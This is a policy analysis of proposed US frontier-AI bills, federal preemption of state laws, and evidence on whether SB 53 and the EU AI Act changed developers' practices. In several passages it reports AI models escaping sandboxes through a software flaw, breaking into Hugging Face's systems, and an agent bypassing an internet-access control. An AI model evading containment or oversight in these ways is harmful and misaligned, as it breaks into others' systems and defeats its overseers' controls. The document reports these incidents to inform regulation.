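Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and codebreaking, access to covered models before release or after a substantial change. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His argument is persuasive for weapons, where the relevant knowledge is often classified. But the bill would not require a review before internal testing, so it would not have covered the agents OpenAI was testing internally in July.

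In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy, with steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have negotiated a bill based on a *duty of care*. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, rather than follow a list of procedures. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The senators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).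 A duty of care can adapt to new dangers, but a developer may not learn what counts as reasonable until it is in a dispute. Aides and a lobbyist described these terms in September, when the negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require testing, public reports, whistleblower protection and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. All other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend one.

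Anthropic would be writing rules for itself. It would accept duties that also bind its competitors, and in June its chief executive had already called for compulsory third-party testing, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). But the draft would also protect Anthropic from another order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed comes near the draft's threshold for blocking a model.

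OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a weaker government role. It supports compulsory evaluation by CAISI before the most capable models go on sale, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

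The table compares the four main proposals. The coverage figures for Anthropic's bill come from the policy framework it published in June.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | American AI Security Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Developers of "covered" models, under Commerce rules | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of very large models with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
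| Before release | Publish a report on the model | Submit the model to the NSA | Take reasonable precautions; role of government tests disputed | Test for serious risks |
| Who decides on release | Developer | Developer, normally after following NSA recommendations | Developer, unless the government blocks it | Developer |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | NSA, in effect | Federal government | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
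| Proof needed | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Dangerous abilities found in review | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Foreseeable, near-term risk at the same level of harm, from a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
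| State laws overridden | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Not reported | State AI laws, extent unclear | Some rules on the same three subjects |

### One model under two designs

A hypothetical AI model can find unknown flaws in the software that controls water-treatment plants. Its safeguards block most, but not all, requests for help attacking that software.

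The American AI Security Act would require a developer to give the NSA access to its model and wait up to 30 days for a review, which the agency could extend once by another 30. If testers got the model to produce a working attack on day 28, the agency could recommend a better filter and extend the review. The developer would then have four days to build the filter if a second round of tests also took 28 days. It normally couldn't release the model until it had followed the recommendation. The NSA wouldn't have to show that anyone planned an attack or estimate how many people it would hurt.

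The NSA could easily be too short of staff to complete a review by day 60, in which case the developer can release the model with its safeguards unchanged. If five developers each submitted four new or substantially modified models a year, and every review took 60 days, the agency would be running an average of 20 × 60 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.3 reviews at a time. The deadline prevents officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but it also makes the bill's protection depend on the NSA's budget.

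Under Anthropic's draft, the developer tests the model, publishes its report and releases the model when it chooses. An outside evaluator that sees an imminent risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce must then persuade a judge that the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Proof that the model can attack one plant would probably not be enough. Commerce could not meet the standard if its own experts expected $700 million in damage and few injuries. Customers could keep using the model until the judge ruled.

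Compared with the court design, the NSA design is more likely to delay a harmless model but less likely to leave a dangerous one on sale. A judge would protect against a government that acts without evidence, as Anthropic says happened in June. But a court order is almost useless once a developer has published a model's weights, so open-weight models have to be reviewed before release. The FRONTIER Act is a compromise because the Secretary can act immediately but must defend the decision afterwards. Its threshold for harm, however, is as high as the one in Anthropic's draft.

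### Preemption: a floor or a ceiling

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without putting federal safety rules in place. The Senate removed that moratorium from a budget bill in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add preemption (overriding state law with federal law) to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

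President Trump then tried to limit state laws by executive order in December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so this one directed the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with AI laws it considered onerous, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains. It also created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The task force has to show that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, which is difficult when Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and Broadband Breakfast reported in June that the effort had stalled in the courts.

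A federal statute can set a floor, which lets states impose stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. For example, if Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a state could enforce a 24-hour deadline only if the federal rule were a floor.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state laws this is meant to cover. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, all state laws specifically on how developers build models, including California's rules on training-data summaries. The July bill covers fewer subjects, and its summary gives no expiry date.

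States would keep their general laws, so California's unfair-competition and nuisance claims against OpenAI would probably survive. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties. For the largest developers, the federal rules would be stricter than California's SB 53 on audits, deadlines and penalties. Some smaller companies would have fewer duties than under SB 53. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need a safety framework in California but not under the FRONTIER Act.

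By December Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and leave stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

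### The arguments over a single national rule

The sponsors mainly argue that developers need one clear standard. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsors the bill, warned against falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), she also cited the Hugging Face break-in as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

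The patchwork of state laws is so far a small problem for frontier developers, because the three laws are very similar. OpenAI calls them "harmonized" but still wants Congress to override them with a federal law based on what the states have already agreed, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A federal ceiling would give the company little relief from today's rules, but would protect it from stricter ones that states might pass later.

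Opponents of preemption say this is why states should keep their powers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called state legislators "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress has stalled. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, also opposes preemption. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in June the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the discussion draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", while the industry groups BSA and ITI supported it.

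The opponents' argument is strong against a federal ceiling on state rules with no expiry date, because Congress would have to act again whenever a new danger appeared, and it has been slow to act even once. The argument is weaker against federal testing, because no state has the NSA's classified knowledge, and a state can't easily order a halt to a model that its developer trains and runs elsewhere. A federal floor would let the federal government test models while states experimented with stricter audits and reporting. Developers would dislike a floor because it would leave the patchwork of state rules in place.

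Some members of Congress want much stronger measures. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is far more modest and would only require developers to report dangerous activity within seven days.

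### Where the bills stood after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But by 1 December his co-author was preparing to go ahead without him. The American AI Security Act was with the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. The Senate negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote in September, and Crowell & Moring's November survey of frontier-safety bills doesn't include their draft. No member of Congress had introduced Anthropic's proposal.

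Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they will control the committees and decide which bills reach a vote. Thune and Cruz will lose that control, and Trahan will need Obernolte's support less than before.

The new Democratic majority can't pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than they have. Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements such as the September Accord, so a bill with compulsory reviews would probably need many Republican votes. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen House members, too few to supply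 those votes.

Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. If those states pass frontier AI laws, developers will have a stronger reason to accept strict federal duties in exchange for preemption. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in November, will vote on that exchange. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines, but if he voted for a bill that bars states from setting stricter rules, he would be voting to override his own law.

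## What developers changed, and whether the rules caused it

While Congress debates, developers of frontier models already have binding duties under the EU's AI Act, since August 2025, and California's SB 53, since January 2026. Since then they have published new safety documents, weakened some old promises, disclosed break-ins by their own models and paused some of their work. It is hard to tell how much of this the law caused, because they were also dealing with accidents, lawsuits, customers and rivals. In October 2026, for instance, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, as Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Investors are another source of pressure, since they can use a published framework to judge a company's exposure to risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*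 (2025).

Legislators also copied what leading companies already did. The opening findings of SB 53, included in the compliance dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), acknowledge that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported enough. CSIS found that the state bills closest to industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. It also doubts that the EU's rules were the model for the others. A developer that publishes a framework after such a law takes effect might therefore have done so without the law.

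### Evidence that would separate the causes

Five kinds of evidence would help to show that a law caused a change:

- **Timing:** companies with different customers and different accidents make the change around the same legal deadline.
- **Wording:** their documents contain details that only the law asks for.
- **Comparison:** companies under the law change more than similar companies outside it.
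- **Cost:** a company does something expensive that it had previously refused to do.
- **Reversal:** the practice fades after the law goes away.

The export-control order of June 2026 is the clearest case of a rule changing what a developer did. Anthropic had refused an informal request to shut down Fable 5, and did so only after the order arrived. When President Trump ended the federal duty to report on large models in January 2025, outsiders should have been able to test whether that duty had affected developers by comparing what they did before and after. They can't make that comparison because the companies' reports were confidential.

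### The documents written for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. The company was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said the framework would be its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law.

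The timing suggests that SB 53 caused Anthropic to write the document. The timing is much weaker evidence that the law changed the company's practices, because Anthropic described much of the content as an evolution of what it had done for years.

OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before the European Commission could impose fines. OpenAI (2026) likewise kept its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach. The new document's wording shows the influence of both laws.

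| Provision in OpenAI's legal document | Matching rule |
|---|---|
| Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which also counts serious injuries |
| Manipulation is one of four risk categories | EU code |
| OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models | EU code |
| OpenAI publishes a changelog and justifications within 30 days of a material update | SB 53 |
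| The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk | EU rules, for which that subsidiary is responsible |

Customers or rivals probably would not have led OpenAI to adopt this particular set of deadlines and definitions. But most of these provisions concern paperwork and responsibility, and the document is often vague where the EU code is more demanding. The code normally requires outside evaluators, whereas OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts. OpenAI also calls most of its risk levels for loss of control exploratory and sets none for manipulation. The published document is a summary of the framework OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office, so the full version may be more precise.

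Google, Meta and xAI also published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta gave more detail on how it identifies risks and how each could lead to harm. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. These additions fit the new laws, since the EU code covers manipulation and SB 53 covers internal use. But xAI's framework has no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model, so it would be hard for a regulator to show that xAI had broken it.

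SB 53 may explain why the frameworks of the five American companies in the index became more detailed, but not why those companies have frameworks. METR's list already included documents from all five in March 2025, six months before California's governor signed the law. The comparison test alone would suggest that the law made the difference, because these five are within reach of SB 53 and are the only companies of the nine in the index with full published frameworks. The reviewers urged the other four to publish one. Three of these are in China (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and one is in France (Mistral).

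Mistral received the lowest score of the nine companies, even though it is based in the EU and signed the whole EU code. This is surprising if strict law makes companies safer. Part of the reason may be that the code has developers send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral could have one that the reviewers never saw.

### Voluntary promises outside the legal document

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote a second document for regulators, separating the promises that the law clearly enforces from those it may not enforce. The dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the separation matters. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk under its voluntary Preparedness Framework and activated the associated safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the Midas Project said OpenAI had omitted the framework's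 safeguards against deception and sabotage.

OpenAI's defence depended on its view that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for long periods. It based this view on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

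The legal document that OpenAI published three months later has no rule like the one in dispute. In it, OpenAI commits to "appropriate" safeguards and to withholding a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If the attorney general can enforce only that document, OpenAI could now break the more specific rule in the Preparedness Framework without violating its duty to comply. He could respond that OpenAI describes the two documents as together setting out its practices, and that SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. OpenAI has not linked the new document to the dispute, and the approach of EU fines explains the timing equally well.

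One sentence in the legal document may still expose OpenAI to a claim that it misled the public. In describing its security measures, OpenAI wrote that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated environments with limited outgoing connections. Less than two months later, its models escaped from such an environment. They exploited an unknown flaw in the one service that could fetch software from outside, then moved between machines until they found one with internet access, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The sentence could be literally true, since there was a restriction and the models got around it. The claim would be stronger if OpenAI knew that the restriction was unreliable.

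### Anthropic's pause pledge

In December 2025 Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", when models become more capable or competition intensifies. Two months later Anthropic dropped its best-known commitment, a pledge in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

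The reason was that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, and no law required the rival to pause too. This is a serious argument, but the new condition removes most of the pledge's value. The pressure to release a model without adequate safeguards is greatest when competitors are close behind, and that is when Anthropic no longer promises to pause.

SB 53 did not prevent the change, because the pledge was part of the voluntary policy and the law lets companies weaken even the frameworks it requires. Anthropic also did not need the law to make the change public. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the company has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of the policy since version 2.2.

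The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost". In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. None promised to stop first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. The timing supports this, since the EU's safety duties had applied for almost seven months when Anthropic changed its policy, and neither those duties nor SB 53 included an equivalent of the pledge to pause.

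### How developers revise their frameworks

Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of its changes. Seven developers had published at least two versions. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each had become stronger, become weaker, moved or disappeared. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of the change.

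Three-quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. Under a strict standard, the companies' accounts failed to identify 64% of material changes. The figure falls to 30% under a lenient standard, which accepts an account that mentions the right subject without explaining the change. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, their accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

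These figures depend heavily on judgement. An AI system from the Claude family did the first round of coding, and no one but Zhu coded the changes independently. Repeated runs agreed closely, but runs of the same model can share mistakes. Zhu also counts any change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, which raises the first figure. The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is better evidence because it appeared in seven of the eight pairs he could compare.

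The study exposes a weakness in both laws. California requires developers to justify a material change, and the EU code requires them to send the new version to the AI Office, but neither requires a list of every commitment they have altered. A company could justify a revision as "simplifying our approach" and leave readers to find out for themselves that it had removed a test. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list their changes, which would take very little work because they already know what they changed.

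Anthropic is more open about its voluntary policy than about the one the law requires. Its Frontier Compliance Framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, each with a list of changes, but Anthropic withdrew the three earlier texts from its portal, so readers can't check the lists. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. SB 53 would no longer allow that omission for a material change.

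### What the two indices measure

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The institute converts the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
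|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Only Meta's grade rose in the period when SB 53 took effect, and four companies' grades fell. If the law had quickly improved safety across the industry, more grades should have risen. But the institute also added indicators on major incidents and military use, which could have lowered a company's grade even if its other practices stayed the same. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its experts choose how much weight to give each indicator. The index also counts signing the EU code as good practice, so it partly depends on the rules whose effect it might help to measure.

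The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures how much companies disclose, not how safely they behave. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power.

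Some of that 18-point fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. It also appeared only four months after the EU's disclosure duties began, and models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply, so it is too early to blame the AI Act for failing to improve the scores. Scores for training data disclosure in later editions will be a better test of the Act, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

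### Studies of compliance

Few outsiders have checked whether developers follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to how new most frameworks are, the shortage of public information and the lack of standard external audits.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) looked for signs of the AI Act among the much larger group of developers who share models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. The study searched 4.2 million description pages, along with discussions and change records, up to September 2026. Fewer than one description page in 2,000 matched the search terms, even before false matches were removed. The pages that mentioned the Act mostly stated who was responsible for compliance, often the user, and rarely explained how anyone had achieved it. Some claimed that the Act did not apply.

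This is good evidence that the Act had little visible effect on ordinary developers a month after fines became possible. It is much weaker evidence about frontier developers, because most people who upload to Hugging Face have no systemic-risk duties, and a company can comply with the Act without mentioning it on a description page.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 tested whether the new duties lead companies to report serious incidents. The coalition of state attorneys general wrote in August that Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI established that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its models on 20 July, according to its own technical report, and announced this the same week.

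| Who learned of the attack | From whom | When | Legal duty to tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Hugging Face | Before OpenAI knew its models were responsible | None reported |
| The public | Hugging Face | 16 July | None reported |
| European Commission | OpenAI | Before OpenAI's public statement | Possibly the AI Act |
| The public | OpenAI | Week of 20 July | None |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Not known | Not known | None, according to the office |

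OpenAI's message to the Commission is the action most likely to have resulted from law. OpenAI had signed the EU code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it contacted the Commission within that limit. It is unclear whether the duty covers a model still in testing, so OpenAI may have reported because it had to, because it wasn't sure, or because the Commission would gain the power to impose fines two weeks later. The law would also be partly responsible in the second and third cases, since a careful company may report even when it is unsure whether it has to.

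Regulation played a smaller part in the public announcement. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, the FBI knew about it, and OpenAI could not count on keeping its role secret. KQED notes that California law requires companies to disclose data breaches, but that no similar rule requires a developer to tell the public that its model broke into someone else's system. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their controls. Other developers may have had no such incidents, not noticed them, or decided not to mention them.

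A shorter reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI report the attack sooner. Under both SB 53 and the EU code, the time limit starts only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it, and a company with poor monitoring may never discover either. Federal law did not require developers to report such incidents. In October the president's Super Intelligence Force assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report them, according to Hashim and Irwin.

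### Why the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work several times in the months that followed. OpenAI's first known pause came before any government demand. The company halted a test model that had escaped its isolated environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. It disclosed this the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

In early August the coalition of state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop all internal tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it had them under control. The attorneys general also told the company to preserve its records and hinted at a lawsuit. The demand was not a court order, so OpenAI could legally have refused.

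In their letter, the attorneys general had asked OpenAI to stop tests, but on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, which had not received the letter, announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Each company had recently discovered that its models were breaking into other organisations' systems, which explains both pauses better than the letter does.

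OpenAI's broader pause in September also followed a technical failure. On 20 September an agent in training got around a control on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI itself would decide when it was confident enough in its additional safeguards to resume training.

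No regulator is known to have ordered any of these pauses, and SB 53 gives California no power to order one. But the law may have influenced them indirectly. After the attorneys general warned OpenAI in writing, the company would have found it much harder to argue that a second attack during similar tests was unforeseeable. The FTC and the European Commission were also asking questions by the end of August. OpenAI's internal messages could show whether its managers discussed these risks when they decided to pause, and California's lawsuit may make some of those messages public.

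Both companies had retreated from promises to pause on their own, yet each did pause on its own within weeks of a serious incident. These pauses don't show that the pledges were unnecessary, because a pledge to pause is meant to stop work when tests reveal a danger, and these companies stopped after their models had already entered other people's systems.

### A comparison with the chemical industry

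It will take years to learn whether voluntary AI commitments change behaviour without penalties, but researchers have studied the same question in the chemical industry. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989, members had to adopt codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents, but they faced no explicit sanctions for ignoring them.

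In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and type of business. This let them measure whether members improved faster than non-members, as well as whether members' factories were cleaner to begin with.

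King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care sped up improvement. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what membership requires.

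The AI commitments have so far produced a similarly uneven record. Only six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories fully met the deadline, and the average White House signatory could document about half of what it had promised. The comparison with Responsible Care is limited, though, because frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, and journalists and researchers can watch each one more closely than anyone could watch hundreds of chemical plants. Leading AI developers also joined early, whereas Responsible Care attracted many of the worse polluters.

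King and Lenox could test a voluntary programme only because a separate law already required members and non-members to report the same emissions in the same way. AI developers face no equivalent requirement. California, the EU and New York define incidents differently, and most of the reports are confidential. Researchers could compare AI developers in a similar way if all of them had to report the same kinds of incident, including escapes from test environments even if nobody was hurt, and a regulator published the results by company.
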